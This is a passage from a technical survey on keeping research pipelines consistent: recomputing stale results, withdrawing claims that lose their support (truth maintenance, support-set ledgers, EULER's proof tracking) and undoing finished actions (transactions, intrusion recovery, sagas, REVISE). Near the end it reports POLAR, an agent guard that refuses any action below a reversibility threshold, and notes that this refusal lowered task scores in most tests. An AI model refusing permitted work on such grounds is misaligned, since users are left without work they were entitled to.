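Some steps take hours or cost a lot of money, so their intermediate results are worth saving. In an example from Kim and Ailamaki, a researcher asks for a two-dimensional map of how a model represents its data. Calculating the map takes hours, but the result is only a few megabytes and drawing it takes a moment. When the researcher asks for the plot again, the system Kim and Ailamaki propose would split the work into two steps and save the map, so that later changes of style need only a new drawing. They also recommend a short trial before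 a long run. In their example, five minutes on a small part of the data would have exposed a bad training setting before a run that used four GPU-hours.

Rerunning only the affected steps also saves work. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built *REVISE*, a system that does this when a user changes an agent's instructions. On two agent frameworks, it made 40.6% and 56.0% fewer model calls than a full restart. None of 15,939 test runs left an outdated output in place, although 15,000 of those runs came from a single load test. The saving depends on detailed records of inputs, and in 48 cases without them, REVISE did a full restart.

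Fewer model calls don't always make the work finish much sooner. On one framework, REVISE halved the time spent on model calls compared with rerunning everything after the first affected step, but the median time to completion fell by only 5.9%.

Checking whether a step can be skipped also takes time. In Liu and colleagues' records, 36 successful reviews by a model required a median of 737 seconds and about 188,000 tokens (word fragments). Skipping the review would have saved time in all 36 cases if the check took 60 seconds, but in only four if it took 900 seconds.

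### Model versions that disappear

A company may replace a model it offers over the internet but keep the model's name. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that OpenAI warns users about changes over time and returns a "system fingerprint" through its interface to help track them. A pipeline can record this fingerprint as an input, just as a careful software build records the compiler version. Similarly, when a model or rule changes version, Li and colleagues' system stops relying on earlier tests of which input changes are harmless until it has repeated them.

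A team may be unable to rerun a model even if it recorded the version. Suppose S sends answers to an online model for grading, and the provider has since replaced that model. If the team reruns R1 but takes R2 from storage, T compares scores from two different graders, and the team can't tell how much of the change in the gap comes from the bug. Listing the grader's version as an input to both scores prevents this, because a new version makes both stale, though the team then has to pay for both reruns. The team can avoid the problem by using a model whose weights it has downloaded, as long as someone keeps the files.

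### When the task itself changes

Comparing files doesn't detect a change in the team's goal. If the team decides that "better" should mean a higher score per dollar, every data file still has the same hash, but C1 no longer computes what the team wants to know. Kim and Ailamaki propose saving the goal as a versioned file with a test that a program can run, such as a gain of at least 0.01. In the worked example, the five-point threshold would become an input to C2, so editing it would make C2 stale.

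*CohortFlow* (Chen, Serapio and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to choosing patients for medical studies. A language model turns a clinician's request into a structured list of requirements. Each step in carrying out the request has a fingerprint based on its operation, dependencies and settings. When the clinician corrects the request in ordinary language, the model edits only the relevant requirements, and the system reruns the steps whose fingerprints have changed and everything downstream of them.

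If a correction raises the potassium threshold from 5.5 to 6.0, the system searches again for patients with high potassium and reruns all the later steps, even if the new search selects the same patients. It has no early cutoff, because it reuses a step only if it can also reuse every step before it. If a correction instead widens the permitted time between high potassium and a procedure from 7 to 14 days, the system keeps the results of the searches for high potassium and for the procedure. It reruns only the comparison of dates and the steps after it.

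Chen and colleagues compared these local edits with regenerating the whole list of requirements, using 126 planned corrections and a small model with 8 billion parameters.

| Measure | Local edits | Full regeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of requirements (F1 score) | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| Average time, correction after completion | 17.1 s | 48.6 s |
| Average time, correction during the run | 38.8 s | 69.7 s |
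| Model calls per correction | 1.90 | 3.07 |
| Total tokens per correction | 4,655 | 3,996 |
| Correct "and/or" logic | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Asked about an ambiguous correction | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Local edits were much faster and about as accurate on individual requirements, but they used more tokens because each prompt was longer. They did worse on the logic that combines the requirements. That gap is based on 35 cases and could be due to chance, although it is plausible that a model editing one requirement at a time would make more mistakes in how they combine. The researchers tested the reuse of database results separately, on only three corrections.

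The model got many requirements wrong under either method. A fingerprint can show that a step matches the written requirements, but not that those requirements match what the clinician meant. If the model misreads a correction, the system will rerun the right steps for the wrong request and mark the results as up to date.

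## Working out which conclusions lose their support

A build system treats all of a step's inputs as necessary. Table T needs both R1 and R2, so the team must remake it if either changes. A claim, however, can remain supported after losing one piece of evidence if the remaining evidence is sufficient. While the team repairs T, the human grading in R3 can support C1 (A beats B), but C2 (A leads by at least five points) has no other support.

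The difference matters most when nobody can regenerate the evidence soon. A build system can recheck C1 once a new T exists. If the rerun will take a week, T is missing until then, and the system has no rule for which conclusions to accept in the meantime. AI researchers and database designers worked out such rules decades ago.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) stores each belief with a list of justifications. A belief is IN if the system currently accepts it and OUT if it doesn't, and OUT does not mean false. Each justification has an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when every belief on the in-list is IN and every belief on the out-list is OUT. A belief needs only one valid justification. The two claims look like this:

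```
C1   justification a:   in-list T       out-list empty
C1   justification b:   in-list R3      out-list empty
C2   justification a:   in-list T, V    out-list empty
```

When the team withdraws T, the program marks every belief whose current support depended on T as undecided. That includes C2, and C1 if the program was using justification a to support it. The program then checks for justifications that are still valid. R3 is IN, so C1 is IN. C2 has no other justification, so it goes OUT.

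Marking beliefs as undecided first prevents circular support. Suppose an agent writes a summary that repeats C2, and a later session cites the summary as evidence for C2. After T is withdrawn, C2 and the summary still support each other, so a program that checked them one at a time would keep both. Doyle's program accepts a belief only if its chain of reasons starts outside the loop, so it marks both OUT.

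The out-list is for beliefs that hold by default. The team could accept R1 with S on the in-list and "known fault in S" on the out-list. When someone reports the bug, R1 goes OUT without anyone deleting it. If the report is mistaken, withdrawing it brings R1 back.

### De Kleer's assumption-based version

Johan de Kleer's system (1986) labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions that imply it. The example needs three assumptions: s, that the script scores correctly; g, that the human graders are reliable; and v, that the data behind V are sound.

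| Item | Label |
|---|---|
| T | {s} |
| R3 | {g} |
| V | {v} |
| C1 | {s} or {g} |
| C2 | {s, v} |

Withdrawing T means dropping s, which leaves C1 supported by {g} and C2 with no support. The labels themselves don't change, so the team can see what a suspected error would affect before acting on it. While someone is still checking whether S has a bug, the labels already show that C2 would lose its support and C1 would not.

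Labels also show when separate pieces of evidence share an ancestor. Suppose the human graders had seen only the answers that S marked correct. R3 would then need {s, g}, and the label of C1 would shrink to {s}, because {s, g} is redundant when s alone is enough. If the script were found to be wrong, C1 would lose its support, even though it appears to have two separate pieces of evidence.

However, labels can become very long. If a claim depends on ten steps all being right, and either of two independent checks is enough to support each step, its label has 2^10, or 1,024, sets. Each additional step of this kind doubles the number of sets.

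### Delete and Rederive

Databases have the same problem when they store the results of a query and someone later deletes a record that the query used. Some of those results may also follow from other records. Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian published the Delete and Rederive algorithm for this in 1993. It deletes every stored result with any derivation that uses the deleted record, directly or through other results, then restores each one that still follows from what remains.

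If the team deletes T, the deletion pass removes C1, C2 and decision Q, which used C2. The second pass derives C1 again from R3, while C2 and Q stay out. (In a database Q is only a record. Deleting it doesn't undo the decision.)

Counting derivations takes less computation than Delete and Rederive. C1 starts with two derivations, drops to one, and never leaves the database. But counting fails for C2 and the summary that cites it. The summary also serves as evidence for C2, so each keeps the other's count above zero. Delete and Rederive removes both and, since it can't derive either again, leaves them out.

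All of these methods end with C1 accepted and C2 not accepted. Unlike the others, Delete and Rederive temporarily removes C1, so readers briefly can't see it.

### Unsupported and refuted

Withdrawing T doesn't make C2 false. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished evidence that undercuts a belief, by removing a reason for it, from evidence that rebuts the belief, by giving a reason to accept the opposite. The bug report undercuts C2 because the old six-point gap no longer counts as evidence. Until the rerun finishes, the real gap could be larger or smaller than five points. The repaired T shows a gap of two points, which rebuts C2 if V shows that chance rarely moves the gap by as much as three points.

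While C2 is only undercut, the team can hold it back and look for new evidence. Work that used C2 only needs to be rechecked at this stage. Once the new T has rebutted C2, the team should record that A does not lead by five points, and may need to reverse the work that used C2.

### The Transactional Research Ledger

Kumar and colleagues apply this logic to the output of research agents. Their Transactional Research Ledger stores the support sets of each claim. It also stores required premises, which the claim needs whichever support set it uses, and other dependencies, such as a library version or a preprocessing script. Those aren't evidence for the claim, but losing one should reopen it. A claim is "live" under this rule:

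```
live(claim) =  at least one support set has only live members
               and every required premise is live
               and every other dependency is live
```

A piece of evidence is live if nobody has rejected or replaced it, the run that produced it is still valid, and everything it came from is live.

C1 has the support sets {T} and {R3}, and C2 has {T, V}. Methods A and B answered the same test questions, so the question set is a required premise of C1. If the questions had leaked into A's training data, neither T nor R3 would show that A is better. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that adding the question set to both support sets would have the same effect, but declaring it once leaves fewer chances to forget it.

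Single links can't represent any of this. A ledger that recorded only "T supports C2" and "V supports C2" would keep C2 as long as either T or V was live.

Each live claim also has a level. Evidence is at level 0 if it has only been proposed, 1 if it has been accepted, and 2 if it has passed checks on its files, run or result. A support set takes the level of its weakest member, and a claim takes the level of its best live set. If T is at level 2 and R3 is at level 1, losing T moves C1 from "verified" (level 2) to "supported" (level 1). "Verified" describes only the records. The original T could have reached level 2 because its files and run were in order.

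When new evidence replaces old evidence, the ledger doesn't transfer the links, so someone has to add them again. In the example, the new T supports C1 but contradicts C2, so an automatic transfer would count a two-point gap as support for a claim of a five-point gap. The ledger's core has no label for a refuted claim. Contradicting evidence makes a live claim "contested", but a claim that has lost its support is "stale" whether the new evidence undercuts it or rebuts it.

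The ledger makes each change on a private copy, checks the copy against a list of rules, and saves either the whole change or none of it. One rule is that a decision in force may not cite evidence that is no longer live. A reader therefore never finds T withdrawn while C2 still counts as supported. With 100,000 claims, each with a piece of evidence and a decision, tracing the effects of a change took 0.2 seconds of a 65-second update. Saving is slow because the ledger rewrites its whole contents each time.

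### Comparison with simpler methods

To test the logic, Kumar and colleagues generated 300 artificial research projects. Each had eight claims, about 14 pieces of evidence, a few decisions, and one manuscript statement per claim. They rejected three pieces of evidence in each project, which gave 815 events that affected something downstream. They compared the results of several methods with an answer key.

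| Method | Invalid claims withdrawn | Justified claims wrongly withdrawn | Invalid statements left in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger with single links only | 20.5% | 0% | 78.7% |
| Withdraw everything downstream | 100% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Full ledger | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Withdrawing everything downstream made errors only on claims that had an alternative support set, like C1, where it withdrew 30.3% of the claims that were still justified. Using single links missed every invalid claim that needed several pieces of evidence together, like C2.

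The full ledger's perfect score shows only that the program follows its rules, because the same researchers wrote the rules, the projects and the answer key. They also chose the mix of claim types and included some that single links can't represent, which guaranteed that single links would do badly.

A separate test compared the ledger with simple versions of Doyle's and de Kleer's systems. Both older methods matched the answer key on all 3,600 events, and the ledger matched it on 3,551. About half of the mismatches occurred where two links connected the same evidence to the same claim, which made the ledger withdraw claims it should have kept. The older logic is therefore at least as good for choosing which claims to withdraw. The ledger adds a way to apply that choice safely to a whole project and keep a history of it.

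### Missing, flattened and false links

The tests above gave each method a perfect record of dependencies. Kumar and colleagues then damaged the record in three ways and measured how many invalid statements stayed in use.

| Damage to the record | Invalid statements left in use |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 5% of true links missing | 17.2% |
| 10% of true links missing | 24.2% |
| 50% of true links missing | 80.9% |
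| All joint support sets flattened into separate links | 57.1% |
| 10% false links added | 23.4% |
| 30% false links added | 61.2% |

When a claim depends on several things, one missing link in the record can keep the claim in use after the thing it should link to is found to be wrong, even if the other links are recorded. If the record omits the link from V to C2, C2's support set becomes {T}, and C2 stays in use when a problem is later found with V. A missing link further upstream can affect several claims in this way.

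Flattening means recording T and V as two separate grounds for C2 when C2 needs both. Counting missing links would not reveal this error, because every link is present. But when T is invalidated, V alone appears to be enough to support C2.

A false link only causes unnecessary reruns when it points to a computed file, but it can cause an escape when it supports a claim. Suppose an agent lists R3 as a ground for C2 because R3 also shows A ahead. R3 doesn't show a five-point lead, but the ledger would treat it as an alternative support set and keep C2 after T was removed. An agent could easily make this mistake, since R3 and C2 are about the same comparison.

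The ledger can't detect these errors from its own records. In another test, Kumar and colleagues left out 40% of the links between claims and their true evidence, then rejected all of that evidence. The ledger showed no escapes, although 40.7% of the claims had escaped.

### Thirteen real corrections

The researchers ran a more realistic test using the 13 software corrections from scikit-learn, scanpy and other projects. For each correction, they entered the old program's output as evidence for a claim, marked that output as replaced, and then entered the new output. In all 13 cases, the claim lost its support, the ledger flagged the manuscript's reference to the old output, and the claim regained its support once the new output was entered. Marking the claim as unsupported took a median of 9.6 milliseconds and recording its recovery took 15.0, not counting the time to run the corrected program.

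This shows that the bookkeeping works on real changes in output. But the developers wrote the links themselves and attached the new output to the same claim every time, so we can't tell from this which scientific conclusions the corrections would have changed. One correction, in the program squidpy, moved a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) from 0.0444 to 0.0209. A claim with the usual threshold of 0.05 would keep its support, and a claim with a threshold of 0.03 would gain support. Another correction, in TabPFN, changed a predicted probability from 0.700 to 0.206, which would reverse a prediction with a cutoff of 0.5.

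The developers also wrote small dependency graphs themselves for ten of the corrections. Using support sets picked out exactly the right items in all ten graphs, compared with six for single links and four for withdrawing everything downstream. Support sets also got all ten right without the ledger's all-or-nothing saving, so that saving procedure doesn't affect the choice of claims.

Nobody has yet tested the ledger on links that a working research agent recorded. Kumar and colleagues have planned a study of at least 60 corrections from 15 or more software projects. For each piece of evidence, two annotators who can't see the ledger's links will judge what would have to happen to a claim if that evidence proved invalid and nothing else changed. If the annotators often disagree, the researchers will treat the categories as poorly defined. Until the study is done, the accuracy of real records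 is the biggest unknown, and the 17.2% figure suggests that even fairly accurate records may not be good enough.

### EviGraph's repair loop

Withdrawing claims is only half of the job if the agent can also repair them. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EviGraph*, describe a research agent that works from a graph of problems, gaps in earlier work, hypotheses, experiments, findings and claims. It repeats the following steps until the graph passes inspection or the budget runs out:

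1. Look for weak items, such as an experiment that doesn't test its hypothesis, or a finding that doesn't match the experiment's logs.
2. Select a weak item and remove the items downstream whose content depends on it.
3. Repair the weak item, then regenerate the removed ones in order.
4. Compare the new graph with the old one. If it has more weak items, or has lost a chain of evidence that was valid before, go back to the best saved version.

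The agent writes a paper only when every claim it has kept has a complete chain of evidence. On tests of automated research, EviGraph had a claim support rate of 37.85%, compared with 27% for the best competing system. That is a clear improvement, but still low for a system designed mainly to keep claims tied to evidence.

In the worked example, EviGraph would regenerate both C1 and C2 after a problem with T, although R3 is enough to support C1. The "withdraw everything downstream" method in Kumar and colleagues' comparison was their reconstruction of this part of EviGraph. They didn't run the original, which also checks meaning and saves earlier versions, so the 30.3% figure is not a measurement of EviGraph. Unnecessary withdrawal also does less damage in a system that regenerates what it removes, because the team would get C1 back after some extra work.

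### Withdrawing mathematical claims in EULER

*EULER* (Ren, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that try to settle mathematical conjectures by translating them into another field, proving a result there, and carrying it back. For a conjecture about sequences of elements from a finite group, the first translation merged repeated elements. A check that converted objects into the other field and back caught the mistake, and a corrected translation led to a counterexample.

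If a translation turns out to fail for some objects, EULER withdraws the conclusions that used it but keeps the theorem proved in the other field, because that proof didn't depend on the translation. If a theorem's assumptions change, EULER rechecks only the translations that use that version of the theorem. Evidence for an old version of a translation doesn't automatically count for a new one.

Many proofs divide a problem into cases, and the theorem needs all of them, much as C2 needs both T and V. For each such theorem, EULER keeps a table of which result covers which case. When a result fails, the table shows which larger theorems used it. The remaining cases may still prove a narrower theorem, so the system can record that theorem along with the region that is no longer covered. The team in the example could similarly replace C2 with the claim that A leads by at least one point, if V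 allows it.

EULER proved 10 of 120 recent conjectures and refuted 3. Its checks on translations reduced incorrect conclusions from 9 to 3. That result concerns stopping errors before other work uses them, which is a different task from withdrawing a claim already in use.

### The exponential time hypothesis

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 tested this kind of reasoning across a whole field. In Doyle's terms, "problem X is hard" had the hypothesis and a conditional theorem on its in-list. Because the hypothesis is now OUT, this justification no longer supports the conclusion, even though the theorem is still IN.

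The strong exponential time hypothesis failed at the same time, because it implies the ordinary one. It states that for every ε above zero there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n), where k-SAT is the version of 3-SAT with k variables in each clause. Computational Complexity gives an example of a result that depended on it, a lower bound for the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to find two vectors, among n, whose product is zero. If the strong hypothesis were true, no algorithm could solve this problem in time n^(2−ε) once the vectors are long enough. The proof only converts k-SAT problems into orthogonal vectors problems, so a faster algorithm for k-SAT doesn't provide one for orthogonal vectors. The lower bound has therefore lost this proof, but it could still be true.

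According to the same post, the new algorithm doesn't help with Subset Sum or Traveling Salesman, because converting them to 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for Subset Sum and 2^n for Traveling Salesman.

Two more hypotheses failed within about a month. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero, and the APSP problem is to find the shortest path between every pair of n points in a network. Researchers had conjectured that no algorithm could solve 3SUM in time n^(2−ε) or APSP in time n^(3−ε) for any fixed ε > 0. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reports that Anthropic found algorithms that take time n^1.9992 and n^2.9995. Any fixed reduction in the exponent, however small, refutes the corresponding conjecture.

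In this case some of the downstream claims are false as well as unsupported. Between 15 and 20 problems convert to 3SUM and back so quickly that either all of them have an algorithm faster than n^2 in this sense or none do. All of them are now known to have one, and the proof uses the same conversions that once supported the belief that these problems need quadratic time.

### Three alternatives that failed together

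Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) describe the 3SUM, APSP and strong exponential time hypotheses as separate foundations for hardness results. Researchers in computational geometry first used 3SUM this way, and researchers in graph algorithms used APSP. Some theorists thought it unlikely that several research communities had all overlooked a faster algorithm, so they proved lower bounds from the weaker assumption that at least one of the three hypotheses was true. Such a bound has three alternative support sets, one more than C1.

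All three alternatives have now failed. The logic of support sets handles this correctly, because a claim with no live set loses its support. But anyone who counted three alternatives as triple protection would have been too confident, because AI systems that are good at finding algorithms threatened all three hypotheses, even though they were logically separate.

Weaker conjectures could restore some of the lost results. In the post on 3SUM and APSP, Bill Gasarch suggests conjecturing that no algorithm solves 3SUM in time n^(1.5−ε). The existing conversions would then give every problem in the 3SUM group a lower bound of the same size. For 3-SAT, the suggested replacement is that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm runs in time 2^(n^c).

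### Listing what used an assumption

The theorems that lost their support are fairly easy to find because their statements include the hypothesis. A search for "assuming ETH" would turn up many of them. Claim C2 was written without its assumption that S marks blank answers as wrong, so the team needs a dependency graph to find the claim.

Conditional results are often reported without their conditions outside the specialist literature. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) discusses computer scientist Moshe Vardi's complaint that press reports oversold theoretical results. One example was the claim that no faster algorithm is possible for edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. The actual result assumed the strong exponential time hypothesis. A news article that omits this assumption still depends on the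 hypothesis, but a search for the hypothesis by name won't find the article.

For formal proofs, software can produce the list. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, and its command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, including those that enter through earlier theorems. A simplified example shows two ways to use the hypothesis:

```
theorem clique_if_eth : ETH → CliqueIsHard := ...

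axiom eth_holds : ETH
theorem clique_hard : CliqueIsHard := clique_if_eth eth_holds

#print axioms clique_hard     -- the list includes eth_holds
```

The theorem `clique_if_eth` has the hypothesis in its statement, so it doesn't need the axiom and is still correct. The command shows that `clique_hard` depends on `eth_holds`, even though its statement doesn't mention the hypothesis. Since that axiom is false, anyone can combine it with the refutation to prove any statement, and no theorem with `eth_holds` in its axiom list can be trusted. The command won't flag `clique_if_eth`, so someone who wants every result that mentions the hypothesis also has to search the theorem statements.

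EULER runs this command whenever it rechecks a Lean proof, and it also looks for unfinished steps and newly added axioms. A clean list doesn't guarantee that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Ren cites a study of 400 graduate-level statements in which 89.5% of the Lean versions compiled but reviewers agreed that only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

### Evidence that comes in degrees

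With support sets, a group of evidence either suffices for a claim or doesn't, but much scientific evidence only makes a claim more likely. In a meta-analysis of 20 trials, no single trial is sufficient or necessary, and removing one shifts the combined estimate a little, so the practical answer is to recalculate it. Kumar and colleagues list the lack of graded support among their ledger's limits. The ledger's levels don't provide it because they measure only how well someone has checked the records.

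C1 would stay live in the ledger throughout the withdrawal and repair of T, but its probability could fall too low for the team to act on it. Suppose the team starts with even odds that A is better than B. The old T is six times as likely if A is better than if it isn't, and R3 is four times as likely. If the two are independent, the odds become 24 to 1, a probability of 96%. With T withdrawn, they are 4 to 1, or 80%. The repaired T shows a smaller lead, so suppose it is only twice as likely if A is better. The odds are then 8 to 1, or 89%. A team that required 90% before acting on C1 should therefore have stopped relying on it.

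Multiplying the odds is correct only if the errors in T and R3 are independent. Both tests used the same questions. If those questions happen to suit method A, both results are biased in its favor and the true probability is below 89%. The ledger cannot record this kind of partial overlap between alternatives.

A refutation can also weaken the evidence for conclusions that don't depend on the refuted claim. The post on 3SUM and APSP reproduces a draft that Gasarch wrote two years before the refutations. One reason he gave for believing each conjecture was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. Theorists believe other conjectures partly for the same reason. A dependency graph wouldn't connect those conjectures to 3SUM, but a long record of human failure is now weaker evidence for all of them. It still counts for something, since the Unique Games Conjecture, another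 hardness assumption that Gasarch favoured, turned out to be true.

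## Undoing finished actions and stopping work in progress

A ledger can take a claim out of use by changing its label, but the pipeline may already have overwritten files, started jobs or sent messages based on that claim. The oldest methods for undoing actions come from databases, and they work best when a mistake is found before the action is finished.

### Transactions and the undo log

A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. Suppose the team's repair has to change the score R1, the table T and the status of claim C2 in a shared database. If the program crashed after the first change, readers would find the new score next to the old table. Grouping the three changes into one transaction prevents this. The transaction ends by committing, which makes all the changes permanent, or aborting, which cancels them.

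To make aborting possible, the database saves each old value in an undo log before replacing it:

```
begin repair
    R1 was 74
    T  was "A leads by 6 points"
    C2 was "live"
commit repair
```

If the program crashes before the last line, the database reads the log backwards and restores the old values. Kumar and colleagues' ledger gets the same all-or-nothing result by working on a private copy.

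### Cascading aborts

Suppose another program reads the new R1, which is 70, while the repair is still running, and uses it to write a summary. The repair then aborts and R1 goes back to 74. The summary now contains a number that the database never officially held, so the database must undo the summary and then anything that read it, which is called a cascading abort.

A system can prevent this by letting each transaction read only values that other transactions have committed. The program writing the summary must then either wait for the repair to finish or use the old value. The wait is short when transactions take milliseconds, but a research step can take days.

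The rule also does nothing about the original bug, because "committed" means only that a transaction has finished. The faulty score of 74 committed normally, so everyone who read it was following the rule.

### When the bad transaction committed long ago

Ordinary undo only reverses changes that haven't been committed. Liu and Hao, writing about attacks on databases, explain that databases are designed to keep committed changes, so their normal recovery methods never remove them. The team could restore a backup from before the mistake, but would lose all the good work done since.

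Ammann, Jajodia and Liu (2002), in *Recovery from Malicious Transactions*, described how to undo only the damaged part. They had attackers in mind, but the method works the same way for an honest mistake. One transaction depends on another if it read a value that the other was the last to write. In outline, the repair has three steps:

1. List the bad transactions.
2. Go forward through the log, adding every transaction that depends on one already on the list.
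3. Go backward through the log, restoring the old value of everything that a listed transaction wrote, unless a transaction that isn't on the list has since overwritten it.

Suppose the team also keeps a leaderboard entry for the best score, which was 71 before someone entered A's 74. The repair restores 71. But if a colleague has since replaced the entry with 77 from an unrelated test, without reading the old value, the entry stays at 77. If the colleague's program first checked that 77 was higher than 74, the update depended on the bad value and is added to the list of affected work.

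Ordinary database logs record what each transaction wrote but not what it read, so this method needs extra records of reads. The team also has to decide whether to allow new work during the repair. Stopping all work is safe but makes the database unavailable. If work continues, new transactions may read damaged values and spread the damage.

The dependency method also undoes good transactions that read bad data, and someone has to run them again. *Rewriting histories* (2000) describes a way to save some of them. It rearranges the history so that the unaffected transactions come first, then looks in the remainder for others worth keeping. Suppose a bad transaction added 40 to a running total and a good one later added 25. The dependency method undoes both, because the second transaction read the total. But additions can happen in any order, so the database could keep the 25 and subtract the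 40. This wouldn't work for a step that chose the better of two methods by comparing their scores.

### Repairing a whole computer

Much research work takes place in files and scripts outside any database. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, described a system called Retro that repairs a whole Linux computer after a break-in and keeps the work of its legitimate users. Retro takes regular snapshots of the files and logs what each program reads and writes. Once an administrator has identified the attacker's first action, the repair goes like this:

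1. Restore the files that the action changed, and replace the action with one that does nothing.
2. Find later actions whose inputs may now be different.
3. Compare the old and new inputs of each, and skip the action if the differences don't matter to it.
4. Otherwise restore the files involved and run the action again, then check whatever used its output.

In one example, an attacker adds an account to the password file, and a user named Alice later logs in. The login program reads the changed file, but Alice's own entry is the same before and after the repair, so Retro doesn't need to repeat her login. This is early cutoff applied to part of a file. Retro can also stop rerunning a program partway through, once the program reaches the same state as in the original run.

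Without this comparison, an earlier system called Taser followed the contamination from file to file and wrongly rolled back hundreds or thousands of files. When Taser's users exempted some files to avoid this, it missed parts of the attack. Retro repaired all the attacks from the Taser paper without either kind of error. It needed no help from the user in six of ten test scenarios. In two others, the user had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the last two, the user had to redo some operations by hand.

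Recording everything slows the computer and fills its disk. A website for submitting conference papers ran 35% slower and produced 4 GB of logs a day, although giving Retro its own processor core removed the slowdown. A computer that continuously recompiled the Linux kernel ran 89% to 127% slower and produced 100 to 150 GB a day. Retro deletes old logs when it runs out of space, and it can't undo an action whose log is gone. A 2 TB disk would hold about a year of logs from the website, or two or three weeks of logs from the kernel computer.

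Kim and colleagues also assume that someone will quickly notice any fault that affects most of the system. If such a fault persists, Retro has to rerun much of the computer's history, and the administrator has to resolve many conflicts. A bug in a scoring script that everyone uses could easily cause this.

Some effects reach people or other computers. If a repair changes what a user would have seen on screen, Retro sends the user a list of the differences. If Retro can't repeat a network connection, it pauses and asks the administrator what to do. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, describes a follow-up system that extends the method to several machines. The system would help with message N only if the partner's computer kept the same kind of records.

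### Sagas and compensating actions

Retro's list of differences is a compensating action, a new action that offsets one that nobody can erase. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem made such actions the basis of a general method in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. They were dealing with transactions that last hours or days, which can block other users for the whole time. A saga divides a long transaction into short ones that commit separately, and each short transaction has a second one that compensates for it. If the saga fails after three steps, the database runs the three compensations in reverse order:

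```
step 1, step 2, step 3, undo 3, undo 2, undo 1
```

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car. The agent then cancels the hotel and the flight.

Cancelling a flight doesn't undo every effect of booking it. The airline may charge a fee, and another traveller may have found the flight full in the meantime. Each step of a saga commits immediately, so other people can use its results before the saga finishes, and compensating for the step doesn't undo what they did. A research team that compensates for an action therefore still has to trace the work built on it.

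In the running example, the team can replace T in its shared store, and anyone who opens the table afterwards will see the right figures. But the partner already has the old table from message N, so the team can only send a second message saying that A scored 70 and leads by two points. That correction helps only if the partner reads it, and it doesn't reverse anything the partner did in the meantime.

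An agent could check whether an action is reversible before taking it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each action from 0 to 1 for reversibility. Actions with an exact inverse score highest, and those the agent can offset at some loss, such as a cancellation fee, score lower. Effects on the outside world score 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a plan to store T and then send N would score 0, even though a correction is possible.

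POLAR refuses any action that scores below 0.80. Kang and colleagues tested it on simulated customer service tasks with six models in three business areas. The average task score improved in only eight of the 18 combinations, and stronger models often did worse. The best model's score on airline tasks fell from 0.660 to 0.541. These scores measure task success but not prevented harm, so they show the drawbacks of refusing actions more clearly than the benefits.

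### Corrections that arrive during a run

A less restrictive option is to hold a message back until the work it is based on has passed a final check. Qi and colleagues do this in REVISE, their system for handling changes that arrive while an agent workflow is still running.

REVISE gives each stored item a version number and records which fields each step reads and whether each field supplied data or determined which steps would run. Suppose the pipeline orders an extra test only when the gap in T is more than five points. The test uses none of the numbers in T, but they determined whether it ran, so a change to T affects it. When a change arrives, REVISE finds every step that read a changed field and everything downstream of those steps. It then handles each step according to how far that step has got.

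Suppose someone fixes the bug in S while the team's pipeline is running:

| Item | Progress when the fix arrives | Affected? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 | Finished | Yes | Recompute |
| T | Running | Yes | Cancel, then recompute |
| C1, C2, K | Not started | Yes | Avoid for now, then recompute |
| R3 | Running | No | Continue |
| V | Finished | No | Reuse |

The decisions to continue and reuse are provisional, because a running step may read more before it finishes. The program calculating R3 might open S near the end to look up how it handles blank answers. REVISE therefore runs each step on a fixed snapshot of the data and lists everything the step reads. When the step tries to commit, REVISE compares this list with every change made since the step began. It rejects the result if the two overlap, if an earlier result that the step used is out of date, or if the list is incomplete.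 A lock blocks new changes between the check and the commit. The check took less than 0.04 milliseconds in each of 800 tests.

External effects, such as sending a message, wait for the same check. If the fix arrived before the step that wrote message N had committed, the message would still be unsent, and the partner would never receive the wrong table.

Qi and colleagues ran 300 tests with changes timed to cause trouble, including changes just before and just after a commit. No outdated output or effect got through. The tests covered a single running program and did not include crashes or work spread over several machines.

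They also compared REVISE with two simpler methods on applications built with the agent frameworks LangGraph and LLMCompiler. The figures are average model calls per run, and the LLMCompiler column covers changes that affected only part of the work.

| Method | LangGraph | LLMCompiler |
|---|---|---|
| Restart everything | 10.0 | 6.00 |
| Rerun everything after the first conflict | 7.8 | 5.19 |
| REVISE | 4.4 | 3.56 |

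REVISE made 43.6% fewer calls on LangGraph and 31.3% fewer on LLMCompiler than a method that reran everything after the first conflict. Both methods used the same dependency records, so REVISE's advantage came from keeping later steps that were unaffected.

The saving depends heavily on those records. In a simulation of 12,000 workflows, REVISE redid 50.0% of the active work with complete records, 81.7% with half of them and 100% with none. Losing half the records removed well over half the saving.

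It's unclear how often a correction arrives in time to help. Qi and colleagues examined 5,825 real sessions with coding agents and found 118 in which a later message waited in the queue while the agent was still working. The agents' replies typically continued for 5.5 seconds after the message arrived, though one in twenty continued for almost a minute or longer. Of the 30 waiting messages the researchers read closely, 20 were real changes to the task, and six of those seemed to leave a separate branch of the work unaffected. Research steps often take much longer than a coding agent's reply, so a correction would have more time to arrive.

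When someone finds an error months later, REVISE can still invalidate committed outputs and recompute them if the records still exist. But by then there are no running steps for it to stop, and any messages it held back have already gone out.

### Reversing an agent's actions

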